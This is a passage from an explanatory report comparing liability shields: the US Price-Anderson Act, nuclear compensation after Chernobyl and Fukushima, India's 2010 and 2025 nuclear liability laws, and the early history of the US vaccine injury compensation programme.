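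The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit would be $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site failed together, as at Fukushima. Owners would owe roughly three times as much per reactor as for an accident at one reactor.

### Why the money would arrive slowly

The Act also limits what owners pay each year, to protect their finances. The current limit is $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.35 billion across the whole pool. At that rate, a full premium would take seven annual payments.

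In the $10 billion accident, the site's insurance and the first year's premiums would provide about $2.8 billion. The total would reach $5.2 billion after the second payment, $7.5 billion after the third and $9.9 billion after the fourth, with the last $100 million or so arriving in the fifth year. Someone who lost a house could therefore wait years for full compensation. The NRC can also lower an owner's yearly payment if the owner is in financial hardship, but the owner must later pay the difference with interest.

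To avoid the delay, the Act requires the NRC to ask Congress for money or borrow it from the Treasury when the yearly limit leaves too little to pay valid claims. Later premiums repay the advance. The NRC can borrow only as much as Congress has approved in a spending law, so both options require a vote in Congress.

A court can also slow payment. If it finds that claims may exceed the ceiling, insurers and owners need its permission to pay out more than 15% of the ceiling, about $2.4 billion. The court must then approve a plan that divides the money and reserves some for illnesses that have not yet appeared. This protects people who fall ill later but makes those already injured wait.

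### Small reactors keep the 1957 ceiling

Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the pool. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's power and how many people live nearby, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Congress has never adjusted that limit for inflation. If it had, the limit would now exceed $6 billion.

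This mattered little while every American commercial reactor was large. But NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. As the Congressional Research Service reads the law, one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and liability would be limited to $560 million. The plant could produce almost half as much electricity as a large conventional reactor, with a liability limit about one-thirtieth as high. An accident there might well do less damage, since each reactor holds less fuel, but the limit does not depend on estimated damage.

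Somewhat larger modules, of 100 to 300 megawatts, do join the pool, but a 2005 amendment counts several at one site as a single reactor if their combined capacity is 1,300 megawatts or less. A plant with six 120-megawatt modules would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of the $995.6 million it could owe if each module counted separately.

### What victims gain and lose

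After a severe release, the Act makes it much easier to win a claim. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the reactor's owner cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. It also cannot argue that the victim sued too late, if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Until 1988, victims also had to sue within twenty years of the accident. Congress removed that deadline, which helps people whose cancers take decades to develop.

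Victims do not have to work out which company caused the accident. The insurance covers anyone who may be legally liable, so if a faulty valve was to blame, the pool pays on the valve maker's behalf. Many other countries channel all claims to the operator. American law lets victims sue suppliers but has the pool pay for them, which affects suppliers' finances in much the same way.

A single federal court handles all the claims, so victims do not have to race each other to different courts before the money runs out. Insurers can make emergency payments immediately, without asking recipients to give up any legal rights.

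The Act's most serious disadvantage is its ceiling on liability. Victims also cannot fall back on their own insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents. Court-approved legal costs come out of the same limited fund as compensation.

The Act bars punitive damages against anyone for whom the US government has to pay under an indemnity agreement, a contract in which it promises to cover their liability. This clearly protects the contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, whose liability the government covers up to $16.6 billion per accident. It may not protect the owner of a large commercial reactor, because insurers and other reactor owners, rather than the government, would pay claims against the owner.

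### The Supreme Court approves the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. To bring the case, they had to show that the law was harming them, so they adopted the industry's argument that the plants would probably not exist without the Act.

A federal trial judge agreed that the cap was unconstitutional. The judge found that it bore no rational relation to the possible damage, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost. The judge also found that it made people near a plant bear the burden of producing electricity that benefited everyone.

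The Supreme Court reversed this decision in June 1978. It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which the challengers could defeat only by showing that Congress had acted irrationally. The Court reasoned that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and that this one was acceptable because an accident exceeding it was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. It also doubted that a utility could pay a judgment approaching $560 million without the Act. It therefore considered a guaranteed fund, which victims could claim from without proving fault, a fair substitute for the right to sue for more.

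This is a good answer if the alternative is a bankrupt utility, but the Court did not try to explain why the limit should be $560 million instead of twice that.

The Court gave two reasons to expect owners to be careful despite the cap on their liability. Federal licensing was strict, and an accident would cost the utility itself a great deal. The second soon proved correct. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, roughly fourteen times what insurers spent on paying and handling the public's claims. But a company's own losses do not rise with the number of people living downwind, so they cannot fully replace liability as a reason to be careful.

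### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, nine months after the decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers had $140 million available and sent staff the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which makes the profession's case for the Act, the insurers opened a local office on March 31 and had advanced money to 2,400 people by April 2.

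The early payments were small. About $1.2 million went to 3,170 people for evacuation costs, or less than $400 each on average, and $92,000 went to 636 people for lost wages. Some families sent back money they had not spent. In 1981 the insurers settled the main lawsuit over economic losses, paying $20 million to people and businesses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund.

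Claims over illness lasted much longer, and the courts resolved the last case in 2003. The Department of Energy says the accident had no direct health effects, while some studies have reported higher cancer rates nearby.

The NRC puts the total cost to insurers at about $71 million, around half of the first layer. According to the American Nuclear Society's breakdown, about $28 million went to expenses rather than compensation. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2018) gave a total of $151 million, citing the state insurance commissioners' association. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other facts, because it exceeds the $140 million of available insurance, yet no other reactor owner had to contribute.

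The accident also exposed a gap in the Act. In 1980 the NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so owners kept their usual legal defences. The promise of payment without proof of fault, which the Supreme Court had relied on, did not apply to the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The rule sending every case to one federal court did not apply either, and people filed suits in both state and federal courts.

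Congress did not change the Act until it came up for renewal, and passed the new law in 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island and two after Chernobyl. The law greatly enlarged the pool and sent lawsuits over any nuclear accident, including lawsuits already pending, to a single federal court. It did not extend the waiver of defences to accidents smaller than those already covered, so the victims of an accident like Three Mile Island might still have to prove fault. The NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

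The Act has handled small claims quickly, but its ceiling is untested because no American accident has gone beyond the first layer of insurance. Other reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, no court has had to divide a limited fund among victims, and Congress has never had to decide whether to pay the remaining claims.

### How the sunset has worked

The Act has always had a sunset, and Congress has always extended it.

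| Year of change | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | August 1967 | $60 million of insurance and $500 million from the government |
| 1966 | August 1977 | Waiver of defences and a single federal court after severe releases |
| 1975 | August 1987 | Premiums of $2 million to $5 million per reactor after an accident |
| 1988 | August 2002 | Premiums of up to $63 million, rising with inflation |
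| 2003 | December 2003 | Short extension |
| 2005 | December 2025 | Premiums of up to $95.8 million; yearly limit also rises with inflation |
| 2024 | December 2065 | More cover for Department of Energy work abroad |

If Congress doesn't renew the Act on time, the NRC can no longer extend protection to new reactors, but existing ones keep theirs for as long as they operate. Congress has missed the renewal deadline for commercial reactors three times, by more than a year in 1987, more than six months in 2002 and nineteen months after 2003. These lapses had little effect because working reactors stayed covered and hardly anyone was trying to build new ones. Each renewal also covered licences issued since 1954, so a reactor licensed during a gap would have gained protection once Congress acted.

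The deadlines did regularly bring the terms back before Congress. The waiver of defences, the industry pool and the large increase in premiums all came with renewals. The Warsaw Convention had no expiry date, and governments took 26 years to agree to raise its liability limit for the first time.

The arguments for renewal have changed little. In 1975 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress that under unlimited liability, victims might win judgments they could not collect. Before the latest renewal deadline, the NRC recommended "only modest changes", and the Department of Energy (2023) argued that there was no adequate alternative to the protection it gives contractors.

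In March 2024 Congress extended the Act for 40 years, twice as long as the 2005 renewal, as part of a large spending bill. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that Congress did this without a hearing. The group also asks why companies that call their new reactors "inherently safe" need protection from the cost of an accident.

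*Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension* (Frazin, 2024) reports the views of other critics. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that removing the cap would give developers a strong reason to build safer reactors. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, thought a severe accident unlikely but possible, and noted that some American reactors share Fukushima's design. Craig Piercy of the American Nuclear Society defended the Act, pointing to the industry's safety record and predicting that electricity would become much more expensive without it. Senators Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat, welcomed the extension.

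Lyman's argument is strongest for companies worth much more than $16 billion, which would have more to lose without the cap. A smaller owner would go bankrupt in an accident that exceeded the cap, with or without it. But removing the cap would not fix the weak incentive below it, where the owner at fault pays no more per reactor than the other owners. Charging the owner at fault larger premiums would address that more directly.

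The next reports to Congress on whether to keep the Act are due in 2061. Congress can amend the Act sooner, but no deadline will prompt it to. Inflation adjustments will continue, but they do not replace the money lost when a reactor leaves the pool, which lowers the ceiling by up to $165.9 million.

The amounts had not changed by July 15, 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*. An amendment in March 2026 applied the rules to reactors licensed under a new procedure intended for advanced designs.

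### What the cap is worth to the industry

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay to insure against damage above it. The government has paid nothing for such damage so far, so economists have to measure the subsidy by estimating the premiums owners would otherwise have paid.

Estimates of the subsidy differ greatly. Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor per year after the 1988 changes. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected what they considered an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000.

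Some of the difference comes from method and from changes in the ceiling, but most of the uncertainty is about how likely a very large accident is and how much damage it would do. The expected yearly damage above the ceiling is the yearly chance of such an accident multiplied by the damage beyond $16.3 billion. The table uses damage figures of $56.8 billion, the highest off-site cost in reactor owners' studies compiled by the NRC, and $200 billion, a common estimate for Fukushima.

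| Chance per reactor per year | Subsidy if the accident costs $56.8 billion | Subsidy if it costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.1 million | $18.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $405,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $41,000 | $184,000 |

Plausible assumptions can therefore produce a subsidy close to any of the published figures. The lowest estimate in the owners' studies, $6.05 billion, is below the ceiling and so implies no subsidy. Critics can point to the two severe releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. Defenders reply that American reactors differ from Chernobyl's and that engineering studies find much lower risks for American designs.

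The estimates also depend on what would happen without the cap. If a company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, the cap saves it nothing in a $30 billion accident, though the public still bears the loss. Estimates of the risk left with the public will therefore be higher than estimates of the benefit to the company.

Even $22 million a year is only about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor, and $600,000 is less than a hundredth of a cent. If investors care only about average losses, these figures are hard to reconcile with Piercy's prediction of much more expensive electricity. The prediction makes more sense if investors refuse to accept even a small chance of unlimited liability.

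A dispute in 2026 suggests that some do. Japan had agreed to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its state-backed lenders feared they might be liable for an accident. The Act already covers anyone who may be liable, which would seem to include lenders. American officials had assured the lenders verbally that they would not be liable, but putting that promise into legal terms could take months or years, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

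## What happens when nuclear damage exceeds the money available

The evidence on very large nuclear losses comes from outside the United States, from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Both did far more damage than anyone had set money aside for. The Soviet Union had no nuclear liability law, while Japan had one that made the plant's operator liable without limit.

### Chernobyl and the victims abroad

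On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes in the first weeks, and farmers in many places had to destroy food, especially dairy products. The disaster cost hundreds of billions of dollars over the next two decades, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019).

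Two treaties already dealt with nuclear accidents that crossed borders: the Paris Convention of 1960, for Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, for the rest of the world. Both make the operator strictly liable up to a limit, require it to carry insurance, and free its suppliers from liability. But the Soviet Union had joined neither treaty, and no Soviet statute gave victims a right to compensation.

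Foreign governments had little chance of recovering the money themselves. The Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the World Court, and lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* doubted that general international law made countries pay for cross-border pollution. Eight years before Chernobyl, a Soviet satellite had scattered radioactive debris over Canada. Both countries belonged to a treaty on damage from space objects, and the Soviet Union paid $3 million, half of what Canada had asked for. It had signed no similar treaty for reactors and refused to pay any foreign victims. Those victims had to rely on ordinary law, where it helped, or on their own governments.

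Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped them much. The treaty required operators to be liable for at least $5 million, a sum defined in gold that was worth roughly $50 million by 2006. It also covered damage only in member countries, which numbered 11 at the end of the 1980s. A farmer in West Germany, which belonged to the Paris Convention, would have had no claim even if the Soviet Union had joined.

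### The agreements of 1988 and 1997

Governments first dealt with the gap between the treaties. Under the Joint Protocol of September 1988, victims in a country that belongs to one treaty can claim against an operator in a country that belongs to the other, if both countries have joined the protocol. This let more people claim but did not increase the money available to them.

Two agreements in 1997 sought to make more money available for compensation. One amended the Vienna Convention and raised the minimum liability limit from $5 million to 300 million SDRs, or about $400 million at the 2024 rate. The operator's government can provide up to half of that. The amendment also gave people 30 years instead of ten to claim for injury or death, and added environmental damage and the cost of preventive measures to the losses eligible for compensation.

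The other agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, created a shared international fund. The country where the accident happens must first make 300 million SDRs available, from the operator, public money or both. If that is not enough, all member countries contribute to a second sum. Half of it is for victims anywhere in the member countries, and the other half is only for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Some governments disliked this preference for foreigners, which they would have had to defend to their own citizens.

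The fund's designers expected the second sum to add another 300 million SDRs if all the major nuclear countries joined. The two sums would then total about $800 million, or 0.4% of the damage from a $200 billion accident. The agreements made compensation for a moderate accident much more likely, but victims and governments would still bear nearly all the loss from an accident like Chernobyl.

Countries with many reactors were also slow to join. By 2006 only five countries had ratified the amended Vienna Convention, and just two of them, Argentina and Romania, had nuclear power plants. The supplementary convention took effect only in 2015, when Japan ratified it (Morgan Lewis, *Lessons from the Ninth Circuit’s Recent Fukushima Ruling*, 2020).

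During the negotiations, some countries argued that governments should be liable because only they could pay for another Chernobyl. The 1997 agreements instead kept the operator liable and used public money to supplement what it could pay.

### Japan's unlimited liability and its exemption

Japan's Compensation Act of 1961 also makes the operator strictly liable and frees its suppliers from liability, but it does not cap the operator's liability. When the tsunami of March 11, 2011 led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore owed compensation for all legally recognised damage.

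The Act exempts operators from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster. TEPCO had an argument for using this exemption, because the earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, and some business leaders urged the government to accept it. The government refused, and TEPCO did not rely on the exemption in the end. If it had applied, victims would have had nobody to sue under the Act. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that the state is normally expected to pay when an operator is excused, so the Japanese government had a financial reason to read the exemption narrowly.

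Later rulings illustrate that an unforeseeable disaster does not necessarily exempt a nuclear operator from liability. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former TEPCO executives to pay 13 trillion yen (about $90 billion) in a shareholder case. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the court held that the executives could not have foreseen so large a tsunami. That finding cleared them of negligence, but it does not help TEPCO, which is strictly liable. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered the company to pay another 90 million yen to 103 evacuees on that basis.

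### How the state kept TEPCO paying

A company with unlimited liability can still run out of money. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would have been paid before the evacuees. To avoid this, Japan created a state body in 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to finance the compensation.

The government gives this body special bonds that the body can exchange for cash. When TEPCO's payments are about to exceed the money it has received, it applies for more, and the body cashes bonds to provide the money. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities pay yearly contributions, which the body uses to repay the government over several decades. The government had issued 13.5 trillion yen of these bonds by 2018, according to The Japan Times (2018).

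TEPCO (2026) reported in its 172nd application that it had received 11.55 trillion yen from the state body and 188.9 billion yen under an indemnity contract with the government. The contract covered the earthquake and tsunami risks that private insurers would not. TEPCO expected its compensation payments to exceed the combined total of about 11.74 trillion yen (roughly $81 billion at the mid-2025 exchange rate) by the end of September 2026. That total is 62 times what the indemnity contract paid.

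More of the money has gone to businesses than to individuals. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) show that by April 2025 companies and sole traders had received about 7.4 trillion yen. Individuals, including people who chose to leave areas outside the evacuation zones, had received about 4 trillion yen. The overall figure also includes some decontamination costs.

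The state has advanced all this money without being legally liable for the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its powers to order better defences. Lower courts have followed that ruling, including the Tokyo High Court, which in December 2023 also reduced the damages TEPCO owed. Claims Journal's *Tokyo Court Holds Only Operator Liable for Fukushima Disaster, Reduces Damages* (2023) reports one evacuee's objection that nuclear power had been national policy.

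### Shareholders, customers and taxpayers

TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment. In 2012 the state body put 1 trillion yen into the company and took a majority of the votes. But the original shareholders kept their shares, which a bankruptcy would probably have made worthless. The rescue also protected TEPCO's lenders.

TEPCO cannot repay the grants quickly from its profits. It forecasts ordinary income of 168.3 billion yen for the 2026 financial year (Japan IR, 2026). At that rate, repaying 11.55 trillion yen would take almost 69 years, even if TEPCO spent nothing on dividends or new investment.

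Electricity customers therefore pay much of the cost. TEPCO funds its contributions from its customers' payments, and the other nuclear utilities can include theirs in the prices they charge. Since 2020 the charge for using the grid has also included a share of the compensation costs, so people help pay them even if they buy power from a company that has never owned a reactor.

Taxpayers pay the interest on the money the government borrowed, and they bear the risk that repayment falls short. The government also plans to recover much of the decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, which will work only if their price rises a great deal. The final split of the costs between customers and taxpayers, neither of whom ran the plant, will not be known for decades.

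### The suits against reactor makers

General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi supplied the Fukushima reactors. In January 2014 about 1,400 people sued them in Tokyo, arguing that the companies had failed to make needed safety improvements to the four-decade-old reactors. ABC News' *Hundreds Sue Makers of Fukushima Nuclear Plant* (2014) reports that the claimants asked for only 100 yen each, about $1, because their aim was to challenge the suppliers' immunity. The court rejected the suit in July 2016, by which time there were about 3,800 claimants from Japan and 32 other countries, according to AFP's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable* (2016).

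Claimants did no better in the United States, where one group sued General Electric even though its members had already received money from TEPCO in Japan. In April 2020, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, rejecting their argument that Japan offered them too little legal relief (JURIST, *Federal appeals court dismisses case against GE over Fukushima nuclear disaster*, 2020).

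A month later another appeals court ruled against US servicemembers who said that radiation had harmed them during relief work after the tsunami. According to Morgan Lewis, the court relied on the channelling rule in Japan's Act. The rule therefore protected an American manufacturer from American claimants, even in a US court. As a result, no court in these cases decided whether the reactors' design had contributed to the accident.

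### India lets operators recover from suppliers

India took a different approach to suppliers because of a chemical disaster. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, which many Indians considered far too little. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering a nuclear liability bill, a court sentenced seven former managers to two years in prison each. The light sentences angered the public and made it harder to exempt foreign reactor makers from liability.

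India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 still required victims to claim from the operator, whose liability it capped at 15 billion rupees (about $170 million at recent rates). But it let the operator recover from a supplier what it had paid if their contract said so, if defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident, or if someone had caused it deliberately. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined left-wing parties in resisting attempts to weaken the rule on defects, according to South First's *Modi’s SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*.

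American reactor makers stayed out of India. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* says India's 2010 liability law exposed suppliers to "open ended liability" and calls this a key reason for their reluctance. That description seems too strong for the recovery rule, because an operator could recover only what it had paid, which was capped at $170 million. Suppliers had more reason to worry about a separate section that preserved claims under other laws. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors in India after 2010, so liability did not deter every supplier.

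### What the law of December 2025 changed

The BJP, by then in government, reversed the policy it had defended. The SHANTI Act, which became law on December 20, 2025, replaced both the 2010 Act and the 1962 law that had reserved nuclear power for the state. Private companies can now apply to run plants. An operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or someone caused the accident deliberately. PRS Legislative Research compared the two laws and confirms that defective equipment is no longer a ground for recovery.

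The new Act also replaced the single cap for reactors with five caps based on a reactor's thermal power, which is about three times its electrical output. The table uses the dollar equivalents in Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025*.

| Reactor's thermal power | Operator's cap, 2010 law | Operator's cap, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | $170 million | $340 million |
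| Above 1,500 and up to 3,600 MW | $170 million | $170 million |
| Above 750 and up to 1,500 MW | $170 million | $85 million |
| Above 150 and up to 750 MW | $170 million | $34 million |
| 10 to 150 MW | $170 million | $11 million |

The operator's cap doubled for the largest reactors but fell for every reactor of 1,500 megawatts or less. The government pays for damage above the cap, up to a combined total of 300 million SDRs (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, 2025). Under the lower caps, taxpayers therefore cover more of the guaranteed total for victims, which stays the same. After a serious accident at a 100-megawatt reactor, the operator would pay $11 million and the government about $389 million. The total of about $400 million is around a fortieth of what the American pool would provide for a large reactor.

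The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* reports that the Act also bars civil courts from hearing matters assigned to the new claims authorities, whereas the 2010 Act had left room for ordinary tort claims against operators. Those claims probably worried suppliers most.

### The critics and the Supreme Court

Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that India's old rule gave suppliers a reason to make safer equipment, because they might have to pay for defects. Operators can still ask for the same protection in a contract, but a supplier with few competitors can refuse. The old rule's effect on safety is hard to judge, because most of the companies it was meant to influence sold India no reactors.

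In February 2026 EAS Sarma, a former senior official, and five others asked India's Supreme Court to strike down much of the Act. Their petition, summarised in Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to provisions of the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026), relies on the polluter-pays principle and on absolute liability, a doctrine Indian courts developed after Bhopal that allows hazardous businesses no exceptions. The petitioners want operators and suppliers to be jointly liable. They also object that the body running India's nuclear plants helps choose the members of the safety regulator.

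At a hearing on August 17, 2026, the petitioners' lawyer said the cap on operators' liability was like allowing them to cut corners on safety. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that Parliament had wanted to attract investment, and that the cap did not stop the court from awarding fair compensation, according to The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026). The court asked the government to clarify this point and listed the case for October 14. If the Chief Justice's view prevails, victims could receive more than the Act provides, but the court would still have to decide whether the operator, despite its cap, or the state should pay the extra amount.

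It is too early to tell whether the new rule will bring suppliers back. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that it had granted no private licences because the detailed rules were unfinished (ANI, *No Private Nuclear Licences Granted Under SHANTI Act*, 2026). It opened a public consultation on draft rules in August. CSIS's *Back in Play* predicts openings for American companies but notes that renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper than new nuclear power.

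### Whether removing the cap changed who paid

Because Japan did not cap TEPCO's liability, evacuees are still winning judgments fifteen years after the accident. If the law had capped it at the 188.9 billion yen available under the indemnity contract, victims would have had a legal right to less than 2% of what they have received, and the rest would have depended on politicians.

TEPCO's unlimited liability affected how the money was repaid more than who supplied it, since the state would have had to advance the money even if liability had been capped. Because TEPCO owed the whole debt, the government could take control of the company and claim its profits for decades. That would have been harder to justify if TEPCO had already paid everything it owed under a cap. Much of the repayment still comes from customers.

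Unlimited liability also did not ensure that TEPCO prepared for the tsunami. JURIST reports that a government assessment in 2002 had pointed to possible waves of up to 15.6 metres. One accident cannot show how much difference a cap would have made, especially to a company that could not have paid for a loss of this size.

### Whether supplier protection outlived the accidents

Supplier protection survived both accidents. The 1997 agreements kept it after Chernobyl, and courts in Japan and the United States upheld it after Fukushima. In 2015, four years after Fukushima, Japan joined a treaty that requires supplier protection. India weakened the protection because of a chemical leak and restored most of it fifteen years later, before any nuclear accident had tested the weaker rules. Reactor makers had leverage because they could refuse to sell to a country whose liability rules they disliked.

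## A compensation fund in place of lawsuits: the US vaccine programmes

In the early 1980s American vaccine makers began to leave the US market, and in 1986 Congress responded with a different kind of liability shield. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars most lawsuits against manufacturers and pays injured people from a fund, whether or not anyone was at fault. The money comes from a tax on each dose.

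Vaccines injure very few of the people who receive them, and doctors often cannot tell whether a vaccine caused a particular illness at all.

### Polio rulings and the swine flu programme

Before 1986, ordinary state tort law applied to vaccine makers. Courts at first accepted that some useful products cannot be made completely safe, so a company that made its vaccine properly and gave a proper warning did not have to pay for side effects.

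The National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) explains that rulings on polio vaccine made it much harder for manufacturers to give an adequate warning. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure its warning reached patients at a mass vaccination clinic, which a company sales representative had helped to run. In 1974 another appeals court held Wyeth liable to a child who caught polio after being vaccinated at a Texas clinic, although the company had only shipped the vaccine to the state health department with a warning in the package. Experts had testified that the child probably caught polio from a naturally occurring virus. The National Research Council thought a sceptical reader might conclude that manufacturers were now liable for all the harm their vaccines caused.

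Insurers drew a similar conclusion in 1976, when the government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. They refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not supply the vaccine without cover. Congress resolved the dispute by making the United States the defendant in place of the manufacturers. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before December 1976, when the government halted the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. By December 1979, people had filed 912 suits against the United States for $1.15 billion, according to *The DES Cases and the Problem of Proving Causation*.

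The swine flu law showed that Congress could move liability from manufacturers to the government within weeks. But it covered only one vaccine, and the makers of routine childhood vaccines remained as exposed to lawsuits as before.

### The whooping cough suits

The next wave of suits concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage in their children. Later research largely did not confirm that it caused lasting brain damage, but manufacturers could not count on juries to conclude the same.

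The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) reports that people filed only nine suits against DTP vaccine makers from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. It also reports that two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and that the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. *DTP Vaccine Legislation* puts the average sum claimed in suits from 1978 to 1984 at $46.5 million.

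The withdrawal was partial. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported at the time that Wyeth was selling its vaccine to Lederle at cost, and that Wyeth and Connaught were still filling existing contracts. At a congressional hearing, Representative Henry Waxman said the price of DTP had risen 2,000% in two years and asked Lederle's president why a dose that cost 20 cents sold for $2.80.

By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose. After the Act took effect, it cut the price four times, to $5.41, and told a meeting that every cut was due to fewer lawsuits and the new programme. Pink Sheet reported that even with a new tax of $4.56, a dose cost 13% less than in 1986. Lederle had an interest in praising the Act, but the fall in price supports its account. This is better evidence for a shield than suppliers' threats to leave the nuclear industry, because vaccine makers did leave, and prices fell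 once Congress protected the industry.

Families also had reasons to want a new system. Many complained that winning compensation in court took too long and cost too much. Public health officials worried that such complaints would discourage vaccination, which prevents outbreaks only if most people take part.

### How a petition works

Suppose a toddler has a severe allergic reaction two hours after a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccination and suffers lasting harm. The parents cannot sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until they go through the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). They have three years from the first symptom to file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, rather than the manufacturer.

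According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), government medical staff then review the child's records, and the Justice Department represents the health secretary. One of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges, decides the case, and either side can appeal.

The outcome of a claim depends heavily on the Vaccine Injury Table, a regulation that lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If a severe allergic reaction starts within four hours of an MMR vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. The Table covers 16 types of vaccine and only 14 injuries. For any other injury, the family must offer a medical theory linking it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect,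 and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. Even then, the family does not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

A successful family receives the cost of medical care and the child's lost future earnings, which the Act does not cap. The Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 and sets the payment for a death at the same amount. Congress has never raised either figure, though each would need to be about $700,000 to keep up with prices since the programme opened in 1988. The fund also pays the family's lawyer, even if the petition fails, provided the claim was honest and had a reasonable basis. In return, the lawyer cannot take a share of the award.

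According to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a dose of MMR, which prevents three, is $2.25. Congress originally set a higher tax on vaccines it expected to cause more claims. The tax was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for the version without the whooping cough component. Since 1997 the rate has been the same for every disease. A manufacturer's tax therefore doesn't rise if its vaccine injures more people, just as a reactor owner at fault for an accident pays the same premium as every other owner.

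### What is left to sue for

A family that dislikes the judgment can reject it and sue the manufacturer. It can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. But the Act limits the claims a family can bring in such a lawsuit, and in 2011 the Supreme Court read those limits broadly.

The case concerned Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures at six months old, within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992. She had more than 100 in the next month and remained disabled. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995. A month earlier, the health department had removed her seizure disorder from the Table, so the law no longer presumed that the vaccine had caused it. The special master rejected the petition but awarded $126,800 for legal fees and costs. The parents then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

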